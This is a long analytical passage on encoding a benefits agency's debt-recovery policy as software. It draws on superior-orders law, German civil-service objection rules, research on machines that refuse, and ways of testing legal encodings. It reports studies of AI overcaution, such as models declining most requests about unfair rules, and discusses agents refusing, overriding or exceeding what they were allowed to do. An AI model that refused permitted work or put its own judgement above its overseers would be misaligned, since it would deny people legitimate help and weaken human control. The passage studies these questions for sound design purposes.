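A human judgement point pauses a program, whereas a duty to refuse, such as the one in clause 6 of the illustration, pauses an order that a person has already given. Armies and civil services have long had to decide how far this duty should go, because subordinates who obey every order are dangerous, but little gets done if they question them all.

### Manifestly unlawful orders

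Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is the best-known rule on unlawful orders. People often take it for a duty to refuse, but it only limits a defence. A person who commits a crime under orders remains responsible unless several conditions hold together. In simplified form, the text in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* comes to this:

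```
an order excuses the person who obeyed it
    if they had a legal obligation to obey
    and they did not know that the order was unlawful
    and the order was not manifestly unlawful

an order to commit genocide or a crime against humanity
    counts as manifestly unlawful
```

An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality is obvious. In the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the District Court of Jerusalem wrote that illegality of this kind flies "like a black flag" above the order.

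Article 33 limits the defence people have after obeying an unlawful order. It does not require a soldier to refuse, so encoding it as "a soldier must refuse manifestly unlawful orders" would change the norm. Encoding it as "a soldier may obey any order that is not manifestly unlawful" would also be wrong, because a soldier who knows that an order is unlawful has no defence, even if nobody else could tell. The French provision in the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order* also limits a defence, but it does not mention what the person knew.

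Under section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act, a soldier must not follow an order if doing so would be a criminal offence. A soldier who follows it anyway is culpable only if he recognised the offence or if it was obvious from what he knew. The duty to refuse therefore covers more orders than the punishment does, so an encoding needs separate rules for the duty and for culpability.

The word "manifestly" reflects a political compromise. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the German diplomat Fin-Jasper Langmack explains that some states at the Rome negotiations wanted no defence of superior orders for international crimes. Others, chiefly the United States, wanted to protect soldiers who cannot assess an order's legality during a war. The resulting rule allows the defence for war crimes but not for genocide or crimes against humanity.

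Some crimes against humanity are far from obvious. A soldier could recognise a severe deprivation of liberty "in violation of fundamental rules of international law", for example, only with detailed knowledge of the facts and the law. The court first applied Article 33 in its judgment on Al Hassan, who had served the armed group that governed Timbuktu. It held that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the same conduct is also a crime against humanity. Langmack objects that this ignores the bargain, since several states had insisted on a defence for all war crimes. Even with the apparent shortcut in the last rule of the code above, somebody still has to decide whether the conduct is a crime against humanity.

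### Objecting before refusing

Civil servants seldom receive orders to commit atrocities. More often an instruction may be unlawful for an ordinary reason, such as a missed deadline. Germany's Federal Civil Service Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the justice ministry, deals with this in section 63, directly after the duty to follow instructions in section 62. It sets out a procedure:

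1. An official who doubts that an instruction is lawful must tell her immediate superior without delay.
2. If he upholds it and she still has doubts, she must take them to the next superior.
3. If the next superior confirms the instruction, she must carry it out, but she no longer bears responsibility for it. She can demand the confirmation in writing.
4. She must not carry it out, even after confirmation, if the act violates human dignity, or if it is a criminal or administrative offence and she can recognise it as one.

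The procedure alerts two people to the doubt and records who made the final decision. But apart from the cases in step 4, an official's doubts can only delay an unlawful instruction. This makes sense in a state where the person affected can go to court afterwards.

Refusing without a good legal ground can harm the person who refuses. A senior non-commissioned officer in Germany's military counterintelligence service refused to obey a ban on using BwMessenger, the armed forces' messaging app, and his superiors' concerns led to a finding that he was a security risk. The Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) dismissed his challenge in *Feststellung eines Sicherheitsrisikos; Verweigerung der Befolgung der Nutzungsuntersagung des BwMessenger* (2025). The provisions listed in the decision include Section 63.

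The agency in the illustration has a stricter rule than the German one. Starting recovery on day 10 would breach clause 2, but it is probably neither an offence nor a violation of human dignity. A German official whose superiors had twice confirmed the order would therefore have to comply. Clause 6 requires the agency's officer to refuse, whoever confirms the order. Copying the German procedure into clause 6 would therefore change the policy, though the procedure is a good model for orders whose lawfulness is in doubt.

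### Clause 6 as three outcomes

For an officer, or for software that acts in an officer's place, clause 6 might become:

```
an order tells y to do act a on day d

refuse and report    if a clear prohibition forbids a on day d

pause and refer      if no clear prohibition is known to apply, but
                     a fact needed for the check is missing,
                     or obeying may require a forbidden act,
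                     or the order relies on something no clause mentions

comply               otherwise
```

In this section, a prohibition is clear if the program can apply it without judgement, as it can with the 28 days in clause 2. The table shows some orders about debts for which the agency sent notice on 1 June.

| Order | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start recovery on 11 June (day 10) | Refuse and report | Clause 2 forbids starting before 29 June |
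| Start recovery on 29 June | Comply | No prohibition applies |
| Start on 11 June, but the record of the notice is missing | Pause and refer | The program cannot count the days |
| Have the money in by 21 June | Pause and refer | The officer may be able to obey only by starting early |
| Recover only from debtors of one nationality | Pause and refer | No clause mentions nationality |

The day-10 order was already invalid because it exceeded the team leader's power, so clause 6 adds only the report. The report should contain the order's wording, its issuer, the prohibition and the date of the notice. The policy doesn't specify who receives it. If reports went to the team leader who gave the order, she could delete them and try another officer, so the agency should name someone outside her team.

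A referral can begin as it does in Germany, with a question to the team leader and then to her superior. If doubts remain, the policy lawyer should decide whether the order is lawful. When the order is to pay a refund under clause 4, the referral needs a short time limit, because every day of delay keeps money from the debtor.

A result of "comply" means only that the program found no reason to stop. An officer who knows that a team leader is pursuing a personal enemy must still be able to refuse manually.

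### How often a refusal would be wrong

Counting days is reliable if the dates are right. Recognising other unlawful orders is harder, and the agency might use a language model for it. As an invented example, suppose 10 of the agency's 10,000 orders a year are unlawful, and the model catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Unlawful orders | Lawful orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
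| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About one flag in twelve is correct. If every flag led to a refusal, team leaders would soon learn that refusals are usually mistakes and press for a way to override them, which would let them override the nine correct ones too. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten wrong refusals for nine right ones. Pausing flagged orders for someone to review would be much less disruptive. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 109 would take about 27 hours a year.

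The same detector would do far better in a corrupt agency. If 1,000 of the 10,000 orders were unlawful, it would flag 900 of them and only 90 lawful ones, so ten flags in eleven would be correct. The share of false flags measured in normal times therefore understates how useful the detector would be in an emergency. But a corrupt manager would probably learn to word her orders so that the detector missed them.

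### Research on machines that refuse

Guide dogs learn to disobey. If a blind handler tells a dog to cross while a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, builds on this example with a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone:

1. The machine has standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants now.
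3. It infers how the handler plans to achieve this.
4. It checks whether the plan is consistent with both sets of objectives.
5. If not, it mediates by asking a question, suggesting another plan or, if necessary, overriding the command.

A simple rule check lacks the step of inferring the plan. Mirsky's guide robot could safely take the next turn, but it infers that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot use, so it suggests another way. In the illustration, this step would catch the order to have the money in by 21 June, and the software could then suggest a lawful start on 29 June.

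The model suits mistakes better than abuse. A handler who walks towards a car wants to be warned, but a team leader who is deliberately breaking the policy would use mediation to find a wording that the program accepts. Mirsky recommends studying disobedience first where people and machines fully share their objectives, and only later in fields like law enforcement. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's capacity to disobey by persuading it to disobey its own safeguards.

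In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) want machines to give reasons for every refusal, and they think the reason should determine who can overrule it. A user cannot overrule a refusal if the machine is unable to do the task or if the act would endanger other people. She can overrule it if the act would endanger only her. She can also overrule a refusal based on illegality, provided she accepts liability and understands that the machine will break a norm. In one of their examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital.

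This would be a poor rule for clause 6, because a team leader could obtain an early recovery by offering to take the blame. Slavkovik and colleagues deny users an override when others are in danger because those people cannot consent to the risk. The same reasoning applies here, since the debtor has not consented to losing the money early. German officials also obey after someone else has taken responsibility, but that requires a second superior and never covers recognisable crimes. An override by the person who gave the order would lack both safeguards.

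### Refusing the wrong people

Language models already refuse many requests, but often they do so to uphold a rule against the people it affects. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 invented requests for help breaking a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, schools and landlords. In the control cases, the rule was fair. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, its content was indefensible, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

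Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers without being told which model had produced them. Two people checked 200 of these classifications and almost always agreed on whether an answer helped.

In cases with a defective rule or a justified exception, the models gave usable advice 24.6% of the time and declined the other 75.4%. In the control cases, they gave usable advice 4.2% of the time. The need for dangerous knowledge explains only some of the refusals, since the models still declined 59.6% of the requests that required none. In more than half of the refusals, the model had first considered whether the rule should be followed.

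The "refusals" include sympathetic answers that pointed the user to an appeal or a lawyer, which for a debtor might be better advice than a trick for avoiding payment. The models were also given only one side of each case. A careful reader can tell from each case that the rule is unfair, but a real chatbot cannot check whether a landlord did what the tenant alleges. The 75.4% figure therefore probably overstates how often the models were wrong to decline.

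The differences between models are harder to explain away. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about defective rules or justified exceptions, while the five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of the control cases, which means much of its help was indiscriminate. Newer models may behave differently.

Clause 6 requires a model to refuse an official who orders it to break a rule, but the study did not test this. An agency should test both this situation and the one the study covered. If its software started recovery on day 10 because a team leader said so, and its chatbot then refused to help the debtor stop the payments, the refusals would protect only the agency.

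### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents be designed to refuse to break the law, above all in government. It contrasts law-following agents, which are loyal to their users only within the law, with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get the user into trouble. The proposal concentrates on constitutional law, central parts of criminal law and basic tort law (the law on compensation for harm) rather than every law, and it might let an agent take some legal risk. Fines and lawsuits are a weak safeguard in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state, so the deployer would have to show beforehand that the agent follows the law.

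This approach does not require encoding the law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can read statutes in ordinary language, look up changes and even consult a lawyer in hard cases. Such an agent could recognise that selecting debtors by nationality may breach discrimination law. But its refusals would rest on its own interpretation, and leading models disagree about unclear provisions. The two methods work well together if the agent refuses when an encoded prohibition applies, and only refers the matter to a person when it relies on its own reading of other law.

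Training may also fail to make an agent reliably law-abiding. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers law-following AI legally feasible. Spanish law, for instance, already recognises entities without legal personality, a precedent for giving agents duties without full rights. But she doubts that developers can embed lasting legal compliance in a model, which is another reason to enforce clear prohibitions in the payment system as well as in the model.

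### What developers tell their models

An agency that buys a model also gets its developer's rules on refusal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) arranges instructions in a chain of command. Developers and users can't override root-level rules, but they can change many of the defaults below them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

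The wording on illegal acts has also narrowed. The blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version told models not to "promote, facilitate, or engage" in illegal activity, while the 2025 revision tells them not to actively break the law. Under the newer wording, an agent that starts an early deduction itself more clearly violates the rule than one that drafts a letter for an officer who will start it.

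Anthropic's rules for its Claude models come closer to conscientious objection. *Claude's constitution* tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage stating that this applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

The January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also limits refusal. It lets Claude object, propose alternatives or decline, but not deceive people, sabotage work or resist being shut down. Claude may report a concern through a channel that someone with authority has opened to it, but for now it should essentially rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. An agency with a rule like clause 6 therefore has to give the agent an explicit reporting channel, since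 the model may otherwise refuse an order without reporting it. The agency should also check which rules cover its product, because the version of the constitution online in late November 2026 is written for general-access models, and some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit it.

### Who answers for a refusal

A person who refuses an order can explain herself to a tribunal and lose her job if she was wrong, but nobody can discipline a model this way. According to Blycha and colleagues, current technical protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or what legal authority it had. Courts are only starting to consider what developers owe the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, claiming the company had tested highly capable models without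 adequate safeguards. That case concerns agents that did too much, but an agent that wrongly refuses could also do harm, for instance by blocking a hardship payment.

Another objection is democratic. If a model can stop a government department based on its reading of the law, the company that trained it gains influence over public policy that no voter gave it. Elected governments are entitled to carry out lawful policies that a company dislikes.

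Both objections are convincing where the law is disputed or the refusal rests on the model's moral judgement. They have little force against the refusal of the day-10 order, because the agency wrote the prohibition, anybody can check the dates, and the software exercises no authority of its own. If the agency wants to start recoveries sooner, it can amend clause 2 openly. In doubtful cases the software only passes the question to a person, who can then answer for the result. A refusal should go no further than leaving the act undone and reporting it. Clause 6 does not give the agent the power to lock the team leader out of her account, for example.

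The alternative to machine refusal is often a machine that obeys everyone with a valid login, and nobody elected that machine either.

### When the officials who could refuse are gone

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may not. Many also hold back because they could go to prison for what they do. Replacing them with obedient agents would remove both obstacles.

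The loss affects ordinary cases too. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a US prison warden who punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue. The system is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, and some states are immune.

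A law-following agent would restore only part of the check that human officials provide. It would refuse an illegal order, but a leader who controls the legislature can make a cruel order legal. Human officials sometimes resist even legal orders by resigning, delaying or talking to journalists. They also use these methods against lawful policies they merely dislike, so a government does benefit from software that carries out lawful policies without resisting.

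The number of people who decide independently also matters. Suppose an unlawful order goes to ten officers, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If ten copies of one model with the same 20% chance replace them and all respond alike, the chance of any refusal is only 20%. Real officers influence one another, so their figure would be lower than 89%, and a well-designed model might refuse far more often than any of them. But whoever controls the model's settings could reduce its chance of refusing to zero in every copy at once, whereas they would have to persuade, threaten or replace officers individually.

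If the agency in the illustration automates its recoveries, no team leader should be able to change the refusal rules for her own orders. Someone outside the recovery department should have to approve each change, and an auditor should keep a copy of every version. The agency also needs some officers who still handle recoveries themselves. An officer who last worked on a case five years ago is unlikely to notice a wrong order that the program has marked "comply".

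## Testing whether the code says what the norm says

Human reviewers will miss some of a program's mistakes, so the agency should find as many as it can before the program decides real cases. It can start with cases whose answers it already knows, then try boundary cases, then use software to check for contradictions and gaps. A second person then encodes the same policy independently, and a lawyer reviews every case where the two versions give different answers.

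The encoder should not be the only tester. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises ordinary people. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice, even when a law student had helped, and they tended to make the law stricter than it is, but the participants did not notice these errors. The participants were students with little time, but real projects can be rushed too. Escher and colleagues note that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids.

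### Cases with known answers

A test case consists of some facts and the answer the norm requires. Someone other than the encoder, such as the policy lawyer, should write the answer before the program runs. Past decisions are a convenient source of test cases once the lawyer has checked them.

The first few cases for the illustration might look like this. In each, the agency sent notice of a $500 overpayment on 1 June.

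| Further facts | Expected answer | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| It is 30 June, and nothing suggests hardship | Recover the debt; recovery may start | 1 |
| It is 11 June | Do not start yet | 2 |
| It is 30 June, and the debtor's letter mentions a hospital stay | Refer to an officer | 3 |
| It is 30 June; recovery began on 11 June, and the agency has refunded nothing | The refund is overdue | 4 |

The last case would catch a program that looks only at today's facts and forgets the early start once 28 days have passed.

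A programmer can use mutation testing to check whether the cases cover the whole policy, deleting one clause at a time from a copy of the code and rerunning the cases. If deleting clause 3 changes none of the answers, no case tests it.

Test cases are less likely to reveal rules that somebody added to the code. Escher and colleagues mention a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that did not appear in any legal text or guidance. The agency can catch such additions by tracing every question in the program back to a clause.

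### Boundary cases

Many mistakes affect only cases close to a threshold. For clause 1, the agency should try debts of $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01, as well as $200.40, which a payment system might round down. For clause 2, it should try days 27, 28 and 29. It can also test how answers change as the facts change, for example by checking that waiting one more day never turns a lawful start into an unlawful one.

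Boundary cases also reveal ambiguities in the text. The policy forbids recovery "until 28 days after written notice", which could mean that the agency may start on day 28 or only on day 29. The examples so far have assumed day 28, but the policy lawyer should confirm this reading.

### Contradictions and gaps

A solver is a program that takes logical formulas and either finds values that make them all true or proves that none exist. The agency can use one to look for any combination of facts that produces two incompatible answers or no answer.

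Catala, the programming language for statutes, reports a conflict and a missing answer as different errors. Heydari and Leowald interpret the first as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and the second as a sign that it has a gap. Either can also be the encoder's mistake. If one rule sets a threshold for overpayments made "before 1 July" and another for those made "after 1 July", an overpayment made on 1 July falls under neither. Heydari and Leowald also report that work in Catala exposed a bug in the official software for French family benefits, which departed from the legislature's intention on some fine distinctions.

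When rules conflict, the encoder needs to know which ones. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a solver to find the smallest set of statements that cannot all be true. Their system, which encodes Chinese criminal law, traces this set back to the text and has a language model revise only those parts. After three failed attempts, human lawyers can take over.

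A consistent encoding can still give the wrong result. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repeat offender had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The applicable rules passed the solver's checks, and the system proposed two years in prison. The actual sentence was one year and two months.

### When several people encode the same text

In double encoding, two people or teams encode the same norm without seeing each other's work. If their versions give different answers, at least one has made a mistake or the text has more than one reading.

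The best-known demonstration is *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which Lisa Shay, Greg Conti, John Nelson and Woodrow Hartzog presented in 2013. Stanford CIS's *Rise of robots means rethinking our laws* gives the number of programmers as 52. They were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets, using the speeds that a Toyota Prius had recorded on an hour-long commute and a list of the speed limits along the route. They had two weeks and three different sets of instructions:

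- One group was to implement the letter of the law.
- Another was to implement its intent, an instruction that Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) also describes.
- The remaining group received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a spoken briefing.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The strictest approach could produce more than 500 tickets on a one-hour drive. A speed limit does not specify whether a minute above it is one offence or sixty, because a police officer with a speed gun never has to decide. Even with cruise control set to the limit, the car drifted above it on hills, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to comply.

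The students had no legal training, and their different instructions would have produced some of the spread anyway. But the problem also occurs in real enforcement. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines the EU rules on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers work, and finds them so unclear in places that programmers end up deciding what is legal. It considers making the algorithm the official law. This would remove any mismatch between law and code, but every bug would be binding until somebody amended it.

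In late 2020, Australian researchers ran the same kind of experiment with three legally trained research assistants, who encoded parts of the Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023, *Encoding legislation*). In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four fair dealing exceptions, which cover uses such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. Their encodings were on average 4.27% similar. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on names for the key legal terms. They then worked alone on three other sections, and similarity rose to 57.64%. The lower figures from Horner and colleagues mentioned earlier seem to come from the same experiment, probably with a different way of counting matches.

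The experiment cannot show how much of the rise came from the meeting, because the second week used different sections, which may have been easier, and the coders had an extra week of practice.

Agreeing on terms beforehand can also hide differences in how coders interpret the norm. If both coders adopt the term "overpayment above $200", their code can no longer differ on whether to add two overpayments together. They should therefore agree only on names for the basic facts, such as the amount and date of each payment, and decide separately how to combine them.

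Even perfectly similar encodings could have been wrong. Witt and colleagues therefore separate technical validation, which checks that code follows the rules of its language and the team's conventions, from what they call legal alignment, in which the team compares the code with the meaning that courts give the statute, considering its text, context and purpose. The coders had encoded only the statute, so the team brought in case law at this stage. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, continues this work and moves further away from literal translation.

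### Finding every input on which two encodings differ

Two encodings can look different and always give the same answer, or look alike and disagree. To tell, the tester has to compare their answers. The illustration's ambiguous sentence about demanding full repayment at once makes a small example. Suppose two coders each chose a different reading:

```
encoding A    (abroad OR stopped) AND over $1,000
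encoding B    abroad OR (stopped AND over $1,000)
```

Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations:

| Moved abroad | Stopped claiming | Owes over $1,000 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **yes** |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **no** | **yes** |
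| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With thirty facts there would be more than a billion rows. A solver avoids listing them all:

1. It looks for any combination on which A and B differ. Suppose it finds someone who has moved abroad, still claims and owes $1,000 or less.
2. It drops one fact at a time and checks whether A and B must still differ. They do without the fact about claiming, but not without either of the others.
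3. It records the shortened pattern: the person has moved abroad and owes $1,000 or less.
4. It excludes every combination that fits this pattern and searches again. Here it finds nothing, which proves that the list of disagreements is complete.

Each pattern covers many cases. In a three-fact example by Vernie and Grabmair, an invented rule lists two grounds for deleting personal data but has no "and" or "or" between them. The solver finds two patterns, each with only one of the grounds applying.

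### Nine models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair used this method to compare nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten provisions came from EU law on data protection, consumer rights, digital markets, AI, public procurement and state aid. Each model encoded each provision once, as a tree of conditions ending in a yes or no. This gave 90 encodings and 360 pairs of encodings of the same provision.

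The models did not use the same concepts. One might treat a request to delete data as a single fact, while another might split it into the ways a person can make the request. Vernie and Grabmair had Claude Opus 4.6 match concepts that meant the same, and then compared each pair of encodings using the most detailed concepts they shared. Pairs with very few shared concepts nearly always gave the same answers because there was hardly anything to compare, so Vernie and Grabmair kept only the 304 pairs in which the comparison covered at least 40% of the concepts.

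About half of these pairs were equivalent, meaning that both encodings gave the same answer for every combination of the shared facts. The others had anywhere from one to tens of thousands of patterns of disagreement. The number of patterns was almost unrelated to how much structure the two encodings shared, with a correlation of 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The models split evenly over Article 5 of the AI Act, on police systems that infer race from biometric data. The article bans such inferences but exempts certain labelling of "lawfully acquired" datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four models treated law enforcement as a separate exemption, while the other four also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully.

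Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms that they had no chance to negotiate. In one test case, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and cannot prove that the customer negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's encoding required both that the term was written in advance and that the business could not prove negotiation, so it classified the clause as fair. GLM-5.1's encoding required only one of these conditions, so it classified the clause as unfair. Vernie and Grabmair agree with GLM-5.1's encoding on this point.

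But GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 also made the same mistake. Both treated writing a term in advance as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", although the directive gives it only as one case that qualifies. Comparing the two encodings could not reveal this, because a solver finds only where they differ. This is the most serious limit of the method, since models that learned from much of the same text may well share misreadings, as may two coders who trained in the same office.

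The study has other limits:

- The models saw one article at a time, without guidelines or case law.
- Nobody measured how often the matching of concepts was right, and Vernie and Grabmair noticed some matches that it missed.
- Each model wrote only one encoding per provision, so some of the differences between models may be chance variation that would also appear if one model tried twice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other models in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 32%. These rates don't show which model is better, because a model that disagrees with the rest may be right.

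### How other studies measure accuracy

Studies of the accuracy of model-written encodings often measure different things. Heydari and Leowald cite a 2025 experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. Catala could read that code, but the code may still calculate the wrong tax.

Horner and colleagues also checked meaning. They had models encode complaint-handling rules from the Australian telecommunications code, and reported promising agreement with experts' encodings. They first checked whether an encoding covered everything in a passage, then put each rule through five checks: syntax; meaning; the choice between obligation, permission and prohibition; the conditions; and the names of terms. A rule that failed one check also failed all later ones.

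```
score = completeness × average share of the five checks passed

completeness = 1 if the encoding covers the whole passage, otherwise 0.5
```

This score can overstate the quality of an encoding. One example from Horner and colleagues lists the situations in which a supplier may close a complaint but omits the general ban on closing complaints. Without that ban, the permissions make no difference, so the encoding doesn't protect customers at all. It still scores 0.5 if the rules it does contain are perfect. Horner and colleagues also compute a stricter score that counts only perfectly encoded passages, which is a better guide for an agency that wants to use the code.

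Vernie and Grabmair describe two further studies from 2026. Nguyen and colleagues had AI agents encode parts of the GDPR, then had a panel of other agents and human reviewers check the results. Most failures came from choosing the wrong level of abstraction, not from faulty logic. This fits the Australian experience, where choosing terms was also much of the difficulty.

Graus compared model-written encodings with a human-written standard by measuring the share of input combinations on which they gave the same result. Some encodings closely resembled the standard in structure but often gave different results. Comparing results is therefore closer to what an agency needs than comparing structure, provided that the human version is right. But this measure counts all combinations equally. Encodings A and B above agree on six of eight combinations, or 75%. If 600 of the agency's 1,000 debtors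 had moved abroad and owed $1,000 or less, they would agree on only 40% of real cases. An agency should also weight the combinations by how often they occur.

### What a passed test proves

If the program passes a set of test cases, the agency knows that it handles those cases correctly. A solver that finds no difference between two encodings proves that they agree on every combination of the facts they share. But both encodings could still misstate the norm, and the solver cannot detect false inputs. For example, two equivalent encodings of the rules behind Robodebt would have calculated the same wrong debt from the same averaged income.

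Disagreements are more informative, but a lawyer can review only a limited number. Vernie and Grabmair grouped patterns with the same cause and kept the simplest from each group, which left 148 cases across all ten provisions. A language model then turned each case into a short story, like the one about the gym. Lawyers can judge a story more easily than a formula, but nobody checked whether the stories matched the patterns, so a reviewer should see both.

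The lawyer's next step depends on the cause of the disagreement:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A coder made a mistake | "And" instead of "or" in the gym case | Correct the code |
| The text has two readings | Someone has moved abroad and owes $300 | Ask whoever controls the policy to choose |
| The norm calls for judgement | One coder calculates hardship from income, and the other asks an officer | Add a human judgement point |

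The comparison finds a missing judgement point only if at least one coder noticed the need for judgement. If both had calculated hardship from the same income limit, the solver would have found no difference. The solver also cannot detect that officers disagree about the term "serious hardship" if both coders treat it as a fact that somebody enters. To find such disagreement, the agency still has to give officers difficult cases to decide separately.

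For a text with two readings, the solver's pattern can itself serve as a temporary referral rule:

```
refer to the policy lawyer
    if the debtor has moved abroad
    and owes $1,000 or less
```

In the meantime, the program can decide the other cases under this clause, because both encodings give the same answer for them. The policy lawyer should get the agency to settle the question for everyone. If each officer chose a reading, one debtor abroad who owes $300 might have to repay everything at once while another could pay in instalments. Once the agency has chosen, the programmer removes the referral rule and adds the $300 debt to the cases with known answers.

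## What formal models miss in the way institutions work

Code can follow a written policy exactly and still work differently from the office that used to apply it, because officers fill gaps in the policy with unwritten habits. Some of these habits keep the office running, but others are good reasons to use software instead.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

In his classic *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky looked at teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He argued that the routines they invent to cope with their work become the policy that people actually experience. These officials have more cases than they have time for, so they have to choose whom to help first and which rules to enforce. Chang and Brewer (2022) note a paradox in Lipsky's account, since these officials have wide discretion but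 also work under dense rules.

In the illustration, an encoder who sat with the benefits agency's officers for a week might notice these habits, none of which appears in the six clauses:

| Habit | What the encoder should do |
|---|---|
| Officers phone people before sending a notice, because many don't open letters | Propose the call as a step in the process |
| Officers accept a photo of a bank statement, although the staff manual requires a certified copy | Ask the agency to change the manual |
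| A debtor offers $20 a week, the officer asks for $40, and they settle on $30 | Leave the bargaining to officers, within limits set by the agency |
| Officers are slower to waive debts for people who were rude to them | Report it, and keep it out of the code |

An encoder who worked only from the policy would leave out all four habits. Somebody with authority has to decide which ones should be kept. Bargaining is especially hard to formalise because it may produce a plan that neither side had in mind at the start. It also favours debtors who negotiate well, so the agency should set limits.

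Few projects include that week of observation. After Australia's Robodebt collapsed, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the responsible agency consult front-line staff when designing programs, and that its senior executives spend some time serving the public themselves.

### Working to rule

In a work-to-rule, employees put pressure on their employer by doing exactly what the rule book requires and nothing more. British railway workers did this during a pay dispute in 1972 and disrupted trains across the country. They also refused overtime, so strict compliance was not the only cause of the disruption.

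The government took the unions to court. In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal held that the workers were breaking their contracts even though they were following the rules. Lord Justice Roskill found an unwritten term in each contract that barred employees from obeying instructions so unreasonably that they disrupted the service. The rule book therefore depended on a norm outside it, which a program containing every page of the book would lack.

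Much of the delay when railway workers work to rule arises because people need time for each check. A program can test hundreds of conditions in a second, but it can still cause problems by enforcing rules that people follow only loosely because strict compliance would do harm. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 debtors whom the agency refers to officers each month can send only a photo of their bank statement. If the software enforces the manual's requirement for certified copies, 600 files stop in the first month. The officers never had to report that the rule was impractical, because they had been working around it.

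### Labels for requests and promises

Office software raised a similar problem in the 1980s. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, designed The Coordinator, an email system based on the philosophical theory that people act by speaking, for example when they make a promise or a request. Senders labelled a message with a type, such as request or offer. The recipient could then promise, decline or make a counter-offer, and the system tracked who had promised what by when.

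The anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised this design in "Do Categories Have Politics?" (1994). She argued that the labels forced the designers' categories onto conversations whose meaning colleagues normally work out between themselves, and that they served to discipline and control staff. In the illustration, a team leader might write, "Could someone look at the Lee file?" She may be giving an order or only thinking aloud, and may prefer to leave that open. If an officer answers "I'll try", the system could record a promise with a deadline.

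Winograd replied that large organisations can't coordinate their work without some explicit, shared categories. He thought the important questions were whether the categories suited the work and whether the people who used them had a say in their design.

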